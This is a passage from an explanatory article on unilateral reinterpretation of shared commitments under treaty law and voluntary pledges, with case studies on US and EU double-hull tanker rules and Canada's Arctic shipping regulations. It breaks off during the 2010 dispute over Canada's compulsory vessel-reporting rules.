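# Unilateral reinterpretation of shared international commitments by states and AI companies

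## What it means to reinterpret a shared commitment alone

States and companies make promises to one another in shared texts, some of them treaties that legally bind states and others voluntary agreements with no legal force. Drafters seldom foresee every situation a text will have to cover, and sometimes one party changes its mind about what the words require. Suppose two states share a lake and sign a treaty requiring every boat to carry "adequate lifesaving equipment". For twenty years, both treat a lifejacket for each passenger as adequate. Then a ferry sinks in cold water, and the northern state announces that from next spring "adequate" will also require an inflatable raft on any boat that ties up at a northern dock. The southern state replies that the word has never meant a raft and that nobody consulted it.

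This is a unilateral reinterpretation because one party has changed its view of what a shared commitment requires without the other's agreement. The raft rule is a tightening, because it requires more than the other party understood the text to require. If the northern state had decided that boats on short crossings need no lifejackets, that would have been a loosening. A party that loosens a commitment mostly reduces its own obligations. A tightening usually causes a dispute only when the party applies it to others, since few treaties stop a state from fitting rafts to its own boats.

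A party that reinterprets a treaty leaves the words alone, stays in the treaty and claims to be complying with it. This is easy to confuse with other ways of avoiding or changing an obligation. If southern boats carried no equipment at all and the southern government admitted it, that would be open breach, with no dispute over meaning. A state that withdraws gives notice and leaves. A state that makes a reservation declares, when it signs or joins, that it excludes or modifies some provision for itself, so the others know from the start what it has accepted. An agreed amendment changes the obligation for the parties that accept it. A reinterpreting party's claim to be complying may be wrong. If the northern state turns away boats that the treaty entitles to land, it has breached the treaty, whatever it calls its conduct.

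### The law that governs treaties

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the basic rules. Under Article 26, every treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a state cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty. The northern parliament's raft statute may therefore be valid at home without changing the state's obligations to the other state.

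Article 31 requires the reader of a treaty to give its terms their ordinary meaning, in good faith, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. To support its reading of "adequate", the southern state can point to how people ordinarily use the word, and the northern state to the treaty's purpose, which is to keep passengers alive. Under Article 31(3), an interpreter must also take into account any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's meaning or application, and what the parties do under the treaty after concluding it ("subsequent practice"), if that practice establishes their agreement on what the treaty means. The twenty years of lifejackets are evidence of subsequent practice.

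The International Law Commission (2018), a United Nations body of legal experts, set out how much such evidence proves in thirteen conclusions with commentary. The UN General Assembly took note of the conclusions and brought them to the attention of states in *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018). The conclusions are guidance and are not binding by themselves. But the Commission also holds that the convention's rules on interpretation apply as customary law, which binds states that never joined the convention. The rules would therefore apply to the United States, which signed the convention but has not ratified it.

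The Commission mainly distinguishes between conduct that shows that all the parties agree and conduct by only some of them. Practice that establishes agreement is an "authentic" means of interpretation, which a judge must take into account. One party's conduct alone is at most a supplementary means, which a judge may consult. The raft rule belonged in this weaker category on the day it was announced. The commentary quotes the appeals body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which considered one party's practice "clearly of more limited value" than the practice of all. It also quotes the arbitrators in a tobacco company's claim against Uruguay, who thought it would be "quite novel" to give substantial weight to one state's later statement.

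Changing a treaty takes more than interpreting it. Article 39 of the Vienna Convention lets the parties amend a treaty by agreement, but it is less clear whether they can also modify it by behaving differently for long enough. An early draft of the Convention contained an article that would have allowed this, and the negotiating states deleted it by 53 votes to 15, with 26 abstentions. Many scholars think that modification by practice is possible anyway, but the International Law Commission found that the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, had never explicitly held that it had happened. The Commission therefore presumes that parties who act under a treaty mean to interpret it rather than change it. It adds that courts give parties wide scope to interpret a treaty together, sometimes beyond the ordinary meaning of the words.

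A party that wants a different rule has good reason to call the change an interpretation, since an amendment needs the other parties' consent. But courts allow wide scope for interpretation only when the parties interpret the agreement jointly.

Article 60 sets out how the other parties may respond to a material breach, which is either an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. In a two-party treaty, the injured state may invoke the breach as a ground for ending or suspending the treaty, in whole or in part. If there are more parties, the others may end or suspend it by unanimous agreement, and a state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any innocent party may also suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes every party's position, as cheating on a disarmament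 treaty might. A state that values the treaty will hesitate to use such severe remedies over the meaning of one word, which gives a party some room to reinterpret a clause while remaining in the treaty.

### Silence and protest

Since agreement is what counts, much depends on how the other party responds to the announcement. The southern state can accept the raft rule in words, object to it, or do nothing. Doing nothing is harder to interpret. Under the Commission's tenth conclusion, silence may constitute acceptance "when the circumstances call for some reaction". Lawyers call silence or inaction in such circumstances acquiescence.

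Two territorial disputes show when one state's conduct can require another to respond. In the *Temple of Preah Vihear* case of 1962, the ICJ found that France had asserted sovereignty so clearly that Thailand needed to react within a reasonable period, and that Thailand had acquiesced by not doing so. In the *Beagle Channel* arbitration, Chile had publicly exercised jurisdiction over certain islands on a basis that could only have come from its boundary treaty with Argentina. The arbitrators counted Argentina's silence as support for Chile's reading of the treaty. Argentina had published maps that showed a different view, but the arbitrators held that this did not relieve it of the need to respond to Chile's actions.

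Silence can count as acceptance only if the silent party also knows of the other party's practice. The WTO's appeals body said a state can learn of another's practice through, for example, notification or discussion in a forum where both take part. It refused to treat mere access to a published court judgment as acceptance. The Commission reads the case law as showing that tribunals do not easily find acceptance in silence, and that they presume strongly against such acceptance where a treaty fixes a boundary.

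A protest is a party's stated refusal to accept another's reading. A protest by the southern state would not force the northern state to withdraw the raft rule, but it would preserve the southern state's legal position, because there can be no agreement on meaning while the parties' positions conflict. One dissenter can be enough to prevent such an agreement. In a dispute over Germany's external debts, arbitrators declined to infer a tacit understanding from several agencies' letters because one agency, the Bank of England, had taken a different view.

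Tribunals are not consistent about this, however. A WTO panel thought that even proof of a shared practice among 76 members would show only that many states differed from the United States. But the European Court of Human Rights found "practically universal agreement" on a point even though two states may not have shared it. A state that objects alone can therefore expect its objection to carry a lot of weight, but not to decide the matter in every court.

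Protest is also more effective when made early. Once the parties have reached a common understanding, good faith prevents one of them from simply disavowing it. Citing the ICJ's judgment in a maritime dispute between Peru and Chile, the Commission notes that a clear disavowal greatly reduces the significance of later practice without reducing that of earlier practice.

The southern state might also put rafts on its northbound ferries while both governments keep their own view of the treaty. The Commission calls such a practical arrangement a *modus vivendi* and does not treat it as a position on what the treaty means. Or the two states may never have disagreed. Parties sometimes apply a treaty differently because they all understand it to leave each of them some discretion, and "adequate" could easily be a word that allows that discretion.

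### Who decides

Inside one country, the southern boat owners would sue. Between states, a court can hear the case only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction, in the treaty or in some other way. No legislature can settle the question either, because the international order has no supreme legislative organ that can impose laws on a state without its consent, as Harrison (2007) writes in *Evolution of the law of the sea*. Some treaties provide for judges, such as the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which sends many disputes to compulsory procedures but lets states exempt certain kinds, including disputes over military activities. Other treaties offer little beyond consultation. No judge heard the dispute of 1985 to 1993 over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences.

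Where no court has jurisdiction, each party interprets the treaty for itself and acts on its interpretation. *Assessing the Interpretive Authority of States*, a legal study of this power, accepts that the parties' authority over their own treaties long seemed obvious, but argues that the international legal order has changed. States now share interpretation with courts, international organisations and committees of experts, but the committees have limited power to bind anyone by default. Under the conclusions annexed to the UN General Assembly resolution, nobody may presume from a state's silence that it accepts a committee's interpretation.

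An interpretation held by only one party is therefore weak evidence in court, but it can still have a powerful effect elsewhere. The northern harbour master will follow it in the spring whether or not a court would accept it, and the southern state will have to decide what it is prepared to do in response.

### Whether acting alone can be legitimate

A party may have a decent argument for acting first even when the law is against it. Daniel Bodansky, a scholar of international environmental law, made that argument in "What's So Bad about Unilateral Action to Protect the Environment?", written for a symposium in the European Journal of International Law (2000). He points out that unilateral acts range from promoting a purely national policy to promoting an international norm, and that one state's action can lead to a shared regime. Because effective joint action is often impossible, the alternative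 to acting alone is often that nobody acts. Bodansky would therefore judge each action, and each failure to act, by whether it brings the desired ends closer.

The obvious objection is that a state that sets rules for other people's ships or goods is exercising a power the others never consented to. In practice only states with large markets or busy ports can set such rules, and their neighbours may answer with measures of their own. Harrison's account of the law of the sea, though not written as a reply to Bodansky, supports the objection. He finds that work through international institutions has largely replaced unilateral practice in developing that law, and he considers continued discussion and compromise there vital to its stability. If this is right, states face the choice between unilateralism and inaction less often than Bodansky suggests, at least where they have a forum that works.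 Harrison's account is a weaker answer to Bodansky where the forum has been deadlocked for years.

In *Transnationalism, Unilateralism and International Law*, Bodansky himself later argued, with Shaffer, that international law should guard against self-serving unilateral action without stopping one country's rules from spreading to others (Shaffer and Bodansky, 2011). They also argued that it should consolidate what is worth keeping from unilateral action.

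Tuna fishing in the eastern Pacific, which they discuss in their notes, shows why it needs to do both. The United States acted alone to reduce the number of dolphins that the fleets killed. In 1998 it joined several Latin American states in an agreement that made earlier voluntary limits binding, so its unilateral action looks like the catalyst that Bodansky described. But the United States went on denying the "dolphin safe" label to tuna caught there with purse seine nets (large nets that encircle a school), even when the boats had complied with the agreement. It did so despite having committed to revising the labelling rules. Mexico challenged this at the WTO, and by 2011 it had won at the first stage.

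Much of this disagreement depends on whether the shared route was in fact closed when the party acted. Bodansky's argument also fits a tightening of obligations much better than a loosening, because a party that lowers its own obligations is not usually supplying a protection that the group failed to agree on. Such a party would have to argue that the old reading did harm or that circumstances had changed, and it would benefit most if others accepted that argument.

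### When the commitment is voluntary

A voluntary commitment is a public undertaking that is neither a treaty nor a contract and carries no penalty of its own. Governments and companies both make such commitments, including AI developers that have promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities. Treaty law does not apply to these commitments, since the Vienna Convention covers treaties between states. Even when there is a treaty, the conduct of non-state actors does not count as subsequent practice under the fifth conclusion annexed to the UN General Assembly resolution, although it may help in assessing the practice of the parties. A company that reinterprets its promise therefore does not breach a treaty, and its rivals do not lose treaty rights by not objecting.

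A company that adopts a looser reading of a shared commitment may damage its reputation, which matters most when it will soon need people to believe another promise. Rivals can keep to the stricter reading and advertise that they do, or they can copy the looser one, which may leave little of the shared commitment. Large customers can write the original promise into their contracts. Domestic law may also apply. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a public promise that a company does not keep can be a deception. None of these responses is automatic, and all depend on somebody noticing the change.

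Interpretation also becomes harder to distinguish from amendment. Many voluntary commitments leave the detail to a document that each company writes for itself. A company that dislikes its own wording can publish a new version instead of arguing that the old wording allowed its new conduct. The other parties can then dispute only whether the new version still meets the shared commitment.

### Ships, and the states with power over them

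Shipping regularly produces these disputes because several states have some authority over the same vessel. States agree rules on ship safety and pollution through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN body, and three kinds of state apply them. A tanker registered in Panama might sail past Portugal on its way to Rotterdam. Panama is the flag state and has the main duty to see that the ship meets international standards. Portugal is the coastal state. Even within twelve nautical miles of its shore, the law of the sea bars it from imposing its own rules on a passing foreign ship's design, construction, crewing or equipment unless they give effect to generally accepted international ones. The Netherlands is the port state and has much more freedom, because the port lies inside its territory and it can set conditions for entry. That makes it a gatekeeper, a party that controls access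 to something the others need, such as a port, a market or a software platform. When a gatekeeper's own rule has spread widely enough, the other states may add it to the shared text through the group's regular procedure. This is called codification, and it means the rule no longer depends on one party's interpretation.

### Five questions to ask of any case

1. What did the text say? The exact words matter, and so do any procedures for changing them and any earlier practice that shows how the parties understood them.
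2. Who changed its meaning, and in which direction? A tightening that a state applies to foreign ships raises different objections from a loosening that it grants itself.
3. How did the others respond? They may have protested, copied the new reading, worked around it or kept silent, and under a treaty silence can have legal consequences.
4. What could each side withhold from the other? The northern state had its docks. The southern state may have had fish or passengers that the north wanted, or nothing much.
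5. Where does it stand now? A contested reading can end up in the shared text, or its author can give it up. It can also stay in force for decades while the other side renews its protest.

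## Double-hulled oil tankers after 1990

The United States treated the world's oil tankers roughly as the northern state treated its neighbour's ferries. On 24 March 1989 the American tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act, which President George Bush signed on 18 August 1990. Section 4115 requires double hulls on ships that carry oil in bulk in American waters, including foreign ships.

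The shared standard was MARPOL, the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, which states had agreed through the IMO in 1973 and revised in 1978. MARPOL already regulated tanker design but did not require double hulls. As the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) explains, the 1973 text required tankers to carry ballast water in clean or separate tanks, and the 1978 revision required new tankers to place those tanks where they would shield the cargo in an accident. The United States added its own double-hull requirement rather than claiming that MARPOL already contained one, and three months later it asked the other parties to add that requirement to the convention.

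### What a double hull does, and which ships the law reached

A single-hull tanker has one layer of steel between the oil and the sea. A double-hull tanker has a second layer inside the first, along the bottom and both sides, and the space between them carries no oil. According to the University of Oregon's summary of the later international rule, this gap is up to two metres. The design guards against groundings and collisions because a rock or another ship's bow has to pierce both layers before any oil escapes. It offers much less protection when a ship breaks up in a storm.

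New ships needed a double hull if their owners ordered them on or after 30 June 1990. Existing ships without double hulls had to leave American trade on a timetable that depended on their size and age. Single-hull tankers in the largest class, 30,000 gross tons or more, had to leave at 28 years old in 1995 and at 23 from 2000. The last single-hull ships had until 2010, and ships with only a double bottom or only double sides had until 2015. The rules affected most of the world's tankers, since the National Research Council counted 3,380 at the end of 1994 and only 340, about a tenth, had double hulls.

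Foreign flag states had never agreed to the double-hull requirement, but the law did not require their agreement because it set a condition for unloading in the United States. Foreign-owned or foreign-registered tankers carried more than 99 per cent of the oil that the United States imported by sea, and the country accounted for about 30 per cent of all oil moved by water. An owner ordering a ship that would last about 25 years could pay for a double hull or build a single hull and lose access to the world's largest oil importer. Because owners cannot change a hull between voyages, a tanker built to meet the American rule also had a double hull when it called at Rotterdam or Yokohama.

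The law did not apply to foreign ships in innocent passage, meaning those that sailed through American waters without calling at a port. Until 2015 it also exempted tankers that unloaded at a licensed deepwater port or transferred their oil to smaller vessels in designated zones more than 60 miles offshore. About 30 per cent of imported crude arrived by those two routes. The National Research Council concluded that this exemption, together with the IMO's slower timetable, had "virtually nullified" the American age limit for large single-hull tankers.

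### The objections and the IMO's answer

The International Association of Independent Tanker Owners (Intertanko) led the opposition in Washington with a team from the British government. According to the association's history, *Exxon Valdez changes the world*, Intertanko called the double-hull requirement "inflexible and undesirable" and warned that it risked "freezing technology". If a law names one design, nobody has much reason to develop a better one. After the act passed, Intertanko placed an advertisement in the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List criticising the United States for acting alone and urging the IMO not to follow.

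A study in Maine identified 15 companies, with 305 ships between them, that would no longer trade to the United States. This is weak evidence about the cost of double hulls, because the same act exposed owners to potentially unlimited liability for spills, which was Intertanko's main concern, and the retirement of existing ships did not begin until 1995. Several owners had already committed to double-hull supertankers and disliked hearing their own association question the design.

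In November 1990 the United States took its proposal to the IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee, where governments negotiate changes to MARPOL. The committee approved a draft in July 1991 for circulation to member states. It also agreed, which Maritime Reporter (1991) described as a concession to the oil industry, to consider other designs if somebody could prove that they protected as well as a double hull. On 6 March 1992 it adopted two new regulations:

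- Regulation 13F covered new tankers. Those above 5,000 deadweight tons (a measure of how much a ship can carry) needed a double hull, a "mid-deck" design with double sides, or another design that the IMO approved as equivalent.
- Regulation 13G covered existing crude oil tankers of 20,000 deadweight tons or more and carriers of refined products of 30,000 or more. At 25 years old, those without protectively placed ballast tanks had to stop carrying oil along part of the sides or bottom, or take an equivalent measure. At 30 they all had to convert or retire.

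The international rule was adopted 18 months and 17 days after the American law. The regulations took effect on 6 July 1993, nearly three years after Bush signed the act.

The main technical dispute was over the mid-deck design, which relies on water pressure. A loaded tanker with ordinary tanks might float 20 metres deep, with the oil standing 26 metres high. If the oil weighs 0.85 tonnes per cubic metre and seawater 1.025, the oil presses on the bottom with 26 × 0.85 = 22.1 tonnes per square metre, while the sea pushes up with 20 × 1.025 = 20.5. If a rock opens the bottom, oil runs out until the two pressures balance. In a mid-deck tanker, a horizontal deck divides the tank, say 12 metres up. The oil beneath it presses down with only 12 × 0.85 = 10.2 tonnes per square metre, so seawater enters and pushes the oil into other tanks.

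An IMO study found the mid-deck design equivalent to the double hull in the total amount of oil lost, but the United States did not accept this. Two members of the Coast Guard's staff explained its reasons in MarineLink's *Double Hull Update*, published in May 1992. No mid-deck tanker was in operation or under construction, and the Coast Guard wanted to measure how often a damaged ship would lose no oil, as well as the total lost. The two measures can favour different designs. A mid-deck tanker has a single plate at the bottom, so a light grounding can breach a cargo tank that a double bottom would have protected.

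The American negotiators also could not compromise, because the act accepted only double hulls. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Double Hull Standards for Vessels Carrying Oil in Bulk* (1995) states that Congress would have to amend the act to allow any alternative. The Coast Guard had reported to Congress in December 1992 that it had found no equivalent design, though it acknowledged that the methods for comparing designs were incomplete. Gray, an industry speaker who favoured the mid-deck, joked about the "535 naval architects in the U.S. Congress", according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Tanker Industry Progressing in Clearing Up Operations*.

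According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *IMO Group Approves Enhanced Design Rules for Tankers* (1992), the United States was the only government to reserve its position, while Intertanko was "very satisfied" because the IMO had left room for other designs. MARPOL's amendment procedure treats silence as consent, so an amendment takes effect unless a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's merchant tonnage, object by a deadline. The United States did not try to block the regulations, but on 23 December 1992, two weeks before the deadline, it declared that they would not enter into force for the United States without its express approval.

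The IMO adopted most of the American rule, but the United States declined to be bound by the result. American law gave smaller ships more time, and the Coast Guard's staff counted about 40 American tankers that would have needed a double hull sooner under 13G than under the act. Staying outside 13G spared those ships the earlier deadline, whether or not that was the motive.

### The European Union repeats the method

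In December 1999 the Erika, a 24-year-old single-hull tanker carrying about 30,000 tons of heavy oil, broke up off the French coast. The European Commission proposed a faster phase-out, and France, Belgium and Germany took a similar plan to the IMO in June 2000. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Phase-Out of Single-Hull Tank Vessels* (2006) records a January 2003 hearing at which Rear Admiral Paul Pluta of the Coast Guard said that American officials had helped France bring the dates as close as possible to those in the 1990 act. Intertanko now also supported a timetable in line with that act, according to MarineLink's *Accelerated phase-out of single hull tankers and CAS* (2001), presumably because two conflicting timetables would have been worse for its members than one strict one.

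The IMO adopted the revised regulation 13G on 27 April 2001. The regulation let flag states allow some newer ships to keep sailing until they were 25 years old, but it also let any port state turn such ships away. A British minister told the UK Parliament (2002) that the IMO's timetable would end single-hull service by 2017, that states could bring this forward slightly, and that EU members had chosen to do so. The treaty thus gave port states some of the power that the United States had used without the IMO's agreement.

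In November 2002, the 26-year-old Prestige split and sank off Spain with about 20 million gallons of fuel oil aboard. American law had barred it from carrying oil to American ports since January 2000. Spain and France took their own measures against single-hull tankers, and on 20 December the European Commission proposed a stricter regulation, which the EU adopted in July 2003. From 21 October, no single-hull tanker could carry heavy grades of oil to or from an EU port.

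However, a port rule could not have stopped the Prestige, which was sailing neither to nor from an EU port, as Timothy Keeney of the US Commerce Department pointed out at the Senate hearing. Only a rule enforced by flag states would apply to such ships, which helps to explain why the EU went back to the IMO so quickly. In an amendment to the draft regulation, the European Parliament (2003) wanted the Commission and member states to seek a similar worldwide rule that year, and welcomed the IMO's willingness to hold an extra meeting in December.

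At that meeting the IMO sped up 13G again and added Regulation 13H, which restricted carrying heavy oil in single-hull tankers worldwide. The EU's law and the IMO's were about five months apart. A later EU regulation (2007) credits the worldwide ban to the Commission and the member states acting within the IMO. The new rules still let flag states grant exemptions, but the EU made a political commitment not to use the 13H exemptions, and ports could refuse exempted ships.

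| Rule | Date | End of the single-hull tanker |
|---|---|---|
| US Oil Pollution Act | August 1990 | 2010, or 2015 for ships with a double bottom or double sides and for those unloading offshore |
| MARPOL 13G | March 1992 | 30 years after delivery, so 2026 at the latest |
| Revised 13G | April 2001 | 2015 for most, slightly later for some newer ships |
| 13G revised again, with 13H | December 2003 | 2010, with extensions to 2015 or the age of 25, whichever came first; heavy oil from April 2005 for tankers of 5,000 deadweight tons or more, with some exceptions |

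The two rounds of amendment brought the last possible date for retiring single-hulled tankers forward by about eleven years. While the first round was under discussion, Japan's transport ministry estimated that the proposals might create demand for an extra 30 million deadweight tons of new tankers in 2003 and 80 million in 2008 or 2010, according to MarineLink. The world tanker fleet totaled about 267 million deadweight tons in 1994.

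### Whether double hulls reduced spills

The best evidence for double hulls comes from simulations of collisions and groundings that the National Research Council commissioned for its 1998 assessment. The simulations covered 36 designs of tankers and seagoing barges, some with single hulls and some with double hulls. The council projected that replacing a single-hull fleet with a double-hull one would prevent four out of five spills from such accidents and cut the volume of oil spilled in them by two thirds. Collisions and groundings had accounted for about 70 per cent of the oil spilled from tankers and barges over the previous 15 years, so total spillage would fall by a little under half if nothing else changed.

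Actual spills fell, but it is hard to say how much double hulls contributed. Pluta told the senators that tankers had spilled 9.7 gallons for every million gallons shipped in American waters in 1990 and 2.7 in 1999, a drop of more than 70 per cent. Senator John McCain, who chaired the hearing, called the reduction a direct result of the act. The National Research Council had earlier found no spill of over a million gallons in American waters between 1991 and 1995, the longest such gap since records began in 1973, but concluded that section 4115 could not explain this because the phase-out had barely started. It thought the major reasons were possibly port inspections and oil companies' checks on the ships they hired. Liability may also have mattered. Spill totals are also volatile, since 18 very large spills had dominated two decades of figures.

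Even a perfect double hull could not have prevented spills from other causes. The Erika and the Prestige, whose losses did most to speed up the phase-out, both broke apart in storms, so retiring old ships may have mattered more in such cases than adding a second hull. Keeney also cited a report from the Woods Hole oceanographic institute suggesting that electronic charts and other navigation technology could be better value than double hulls, especially in busy waters.

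### Whether acting alone weakened the IMO

Andreas Ugland, Intertanko's chairman, told a London conference in 1993 that the United States had set "a very sad example for other countries" by acting alone. He was mainly criticizing its refusal to join the IMO's agreements on spill compensation, but the argument also applies to hull rules. If every large importer sets its own design rules, tanker owners face incompatible demands, and governments have less reason to negotiate at the IMO. Keeney agreed that differing national rules could raise costs for the tanker industry and eventually consumers.

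He also gave the usual reply that the IMO works mainly by consensus and can take a long time, while a country with oil on its beaches faces heavy pressure to act at once. Gerhard Kurz, who ran Mobil's shipping company, went further at the same London conference, calling the United States "a pacesetter" that other governments were now following (quoted in Knott, 1993, *Watching the World Wry Agreement on OPA 90*).

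On hull design, the record mostly supports Kurz. The United States brought its rule to the IMO within three months, the IMO improved it by allowing other designs, and the resulting rule covered ships that never sailed near America. No one can know what the IMO would have done after the Exxon Valdez spill without the act, but Senator Ted Stevens of Alaska recalled going to London to argue about single-hull tankers long before the spill, and wished the IMO had listened. Ugland's worry looks stronger as a prediction that governments would make a habit of legislating first. Ten years later the EU also legislated before negotiating, and it got its way faster. The IMO wrote the common rule both times, but governments that controlled very large markets decided when it would do so and roughly what the rule would say.

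### The five questions

1. What did the text say? MARPOL required protectively placed ballast tanks on newer tankers and had no double-hull rule. It did have a workable amendment procedure, which both the United States and the EU used.
2. Who changed its meaning, and in which direction? The United States, and later the EU, tightened the standard for everyone's ships by attaching conditions to port entry. Neither relied on a new reading of MARPOL's words.
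3. How did the others respond? Owners lobbied and some stayed away, while governments at the IMO adopted a more flexible version. Canada's standards of 1993 drew on both MARPOL and the American act, according to Transport Canada.
4. What could each side withhold? The United States could withhold its market, and the owners their ships. Intertanko's managing director said America might be the first nation to have "tried to blockade itself". By 1993 Kurz, whose own company found the act difficult, thought it less devastating than the industry had first feared.
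5. Where does it stand now? The double hull is part of MARPOL, where the rules are now Regulations 19, 20 and 21, and the American phase-out ended on 1 January 2015. The United States never accepted the IMO's version. It repeated its declaration in 2002 and in January 2005, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *Guidelines Implementing Amendments to MARPOL* (2005) warned American owners that foreign ports might refuse single-hull tankers that were still legal at home.

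## Canada's rules for Arctic shipping since 1970

The United States could demand double hulls because tanker owners wanted to unload at American ports. Canada lacked this leverage over ships crossing the Northwest Passage, a series of straits and channels among its northern islands, because they can sail from Alaska to the Atlantic without calling at a Canadian port. Canada therefore had to claim power over passing ships as a coastal state, which is a weaker legal position than a port state's. It did so in 1970 with a pollution law whose central idea later entered a treaty, and again in 2010 with a compulsory reporting system that it defended by citing that treaty.

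### The Manhattan and the act of 1970

After oil was discovered at Prudhoe Bay in northern Alaska in 1968, American oil companies sent the *Manhattan*, an ice-strengthened tanker, through the Northwest Passage in 1969 to test whether tankers could carry the oil east through the ice. Solski (2021), in *The Genesis of Article 234 of the UNCLOS*, explains that the plan was for the ship to stay on the high seas throughout. At the time, Canada claimed a territorial sea of only 3 nautical miles, which left a corridor of high seas through the passage.

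The Manhattan got through with the help of American and Canadian icebreakers. Byers (2026), in *The United States is the Greatest Threat to Canada’s Arctic Sovereignty*, counts more than ten occasions when the tanker got stuck and a Canadian icebreaker freed it, and argues that Canada "was manifesting its control over the waterway". The rescues don't prove that much, since a state can help a ship without having any right to turn it away. The tanker made a second trip in 1970. The voyages punctured its hull and caused other damage, which made a pipeline more attractive to the oil companies and gave Canadians good reason to fear a spill.

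Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau's government responded by claiming only the powers it needed to prevent pollution, though it could have claimed sovereignty over the whole passage. Trudeau told the House of Commons that Canada had always regarded these waters as "national terrain", but he acknowledged that "a contrary view" existed. In Solski's view, the narrower claim achieved much of what a sovereignty claim could have, with less controversy.

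The Arctic Waters Pollution Prevention Act extended Canada's jurisdiction over foreign ships to 100 nautical miles from land. Inside that zone, Canada asserted the right to regulate how ships were built, equipped and crewed, and to prohibit navigation. Parliament also widened the territorial sea from 3 to 12 nautical miles, which closed the corridor of high seas through the Northwest Passage.

In 1970, states agreed that ships could sail freely on the high seas, but not on where the high seas began. They had failed to fix the width of the territorial sea in 1958 and again in 1960, when a joint Canadian and US proposal for a six-mile limit fell one vote short (Oral 2019, in *Navigating the Oceans*). A 12-mile limit was disputed but gaining support. Canada's 100-mile zone was far wider than anything other states might have accepted.

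Canada seems to have doubted that its Arctic shipping bill would survive a challenge in court. On 7 April 1970, the day before the bill reached the House of Commons, Canada stopped accepting the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction over disputes about marine pollution off its coast. It would have had less reason to do this if it had expected to win. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau explained that international law had not kept up with new realities and that Canada would help develop it. Canada lifted the exclusion in 1985.

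The United States objected immediately, and by 16 April Canada was sending its reply. Other governments protested too, and a legal scholar cited by Solski refers to "a drawer full of protests". As a naval power, the United States wanted its ships to move freely everywhere and coastal states to stop extending their authority. It was concerned about a pollution zone in the Arctic partly because other states might claim similar zones on busier coasts. Its protest meant that it had not acquiesced, but Canada's reservation blocked the obvious way to bring the dispute before a court, so the two governments had to negotiate.

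### How three states wrote Article 234

In 1970 the United States proposed a conference on the Arctic. Canada was willing to discuss only environmental protection and safe navigation, and only "within the framework of Canada's proposed legislation". The Soviet Union, which considered itself sovereign in its own Arctic areas, refused to take part, and the conference never met.

Canada then tried larger forums. At the UN's Stockholm conference on the environment in 1972, it proposed that states should have "special authority" over pollution in waters next to their territorial sea. The conference referred the idea to other bodies. Canada came closer in 1973, at the conference where states adopted MARPOL. A draft article would have barred states from imposing their own design and equipment standards on foreign ships, except in waters where the environment was "exceptionally vulnerable". The drafting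 committee accepted it by 29 votes to 10. The full conference voted 26 to 22 in favour, with 14 abstentions, which was short of the required two-thirds majority. The Soviet delegation had supported the article in committee but withdrew its support on last-minute instructions from Moscow.

In July 1974, at the Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, Canada's delegates argued that the IMO was too slow to protect coasts with unusual dangers such as ice, heavy traffic, and narrow or shallow channels. They said coastal states needed the power to act for themselves. The big shipping states strongly opposed this. Narrow or shallow channels exist all over the world, so the exception might have left much of the general rule without effect.

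The negotiations improved when Canada asked for less. Solski draws on declassified American cables. According to one from 30 August 1974, Canada was willing to confine its idea to "ice areas". In January 1975 Canada and the United States spent two days in Ottawa discussing the Arctic environment together with unimpeded passage through straits. Canada's Alan Beesley called them his most productive talks with the United States in 15 years. The Soviet Union later joined the private negotiations. Most other delegations paid little attention because the Arctic was not one of their main concerns.

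The deal gave Canada treaty recognition for the kind of law it had passed in 1970. It gave the United States a limit on the precedent, since few coastal states have waters that stay frozen for most of the year. The resulting Article 234 is part of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which states adopted in 1982, 12 years after Canada passed its law. Codification took far less time for double hulls. UNCLOS entered into force in 1994.

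### What the article allows

Article 234 gives coastal states the right to adopt and enforce their own laws against pollution from ships in "ice-covered areas". The right extends to the edge of the exclusive economic zone, a belt of up to 200 nautical miles in which the coastal state controls natural resources but foreign ships normally keep their freedom to sail. Canada thus gained twice the distance it had claimed in 1970, subject to several conditions:

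- Ice must cover the area "for most of the year".
- The ice and severe climate must obstruct navigation or make it exceptionally hazardous.
- Pollution must be capable of doing major harm to the ecological balance or disturbing it irreversibly.
- The laws must not discriminate, so Canada could not write a rule that applied to American tankers but not to similar Canadian ones.
- The laws must have "due regard to navigation" and to protecting the marine environment, based on the best available scientific evidence.

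The article does not require the coastal state to consult the IMO or follow its standards. This is unusual in the convention. According to Solski, IMO review is a critical part of the checks on coastal states' power over shipping elsewhere in the treaty. Canada had wanted to act without waiting for the IMO, and on its face the text allows that.

Lawyers have disagreed about how well Article 234 was drafted. Solski quotes one scholar who called it a "textbook example" of treaty compromise and two others who called it a "witch's brew". Both descriptions seem fair, because the negotiators reached agreement on ice-covered waters partly by leaving it unclear how much regard for navigation was "due". That question came up again in 2010.

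### Compulsory reporting from 2010

For years Canada had asked ships in its Arctic waters to report their movements voluntarily under a system called NORDREG, named after the Northern Canada Vessel Traffic Services Zone. On 1 July 2010 the Government of Canada's *Northern Canada Vessel Traffic Services Zone Regulations* (2010) made reporting compulsory for ships of 300 gross tonnage or more, some smaller vessels towing or under tow, and any vessel carrying a pollutant or dangerous goods as cargo. Each had to report before entering the zone, while inside it and on leaving (Government of Canada, 2010). A ship also needed clearance to enter, and a captain who ignored the rules risked prosecution and a heavy fine.

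The zone extended 200 nautical miles from shore. Canada had not submitted the plan to the IMO, and BIMCO, a large association of shipowners, complained that the IMO's navigation sub-committee should have had the chance to evaluate it, according to AJOT's *BIMCO slams Canada Arctic shipping control measure*. The United States sent Canada a diplomatic note on 18 August. It and Intertanko then took the matter to the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee.

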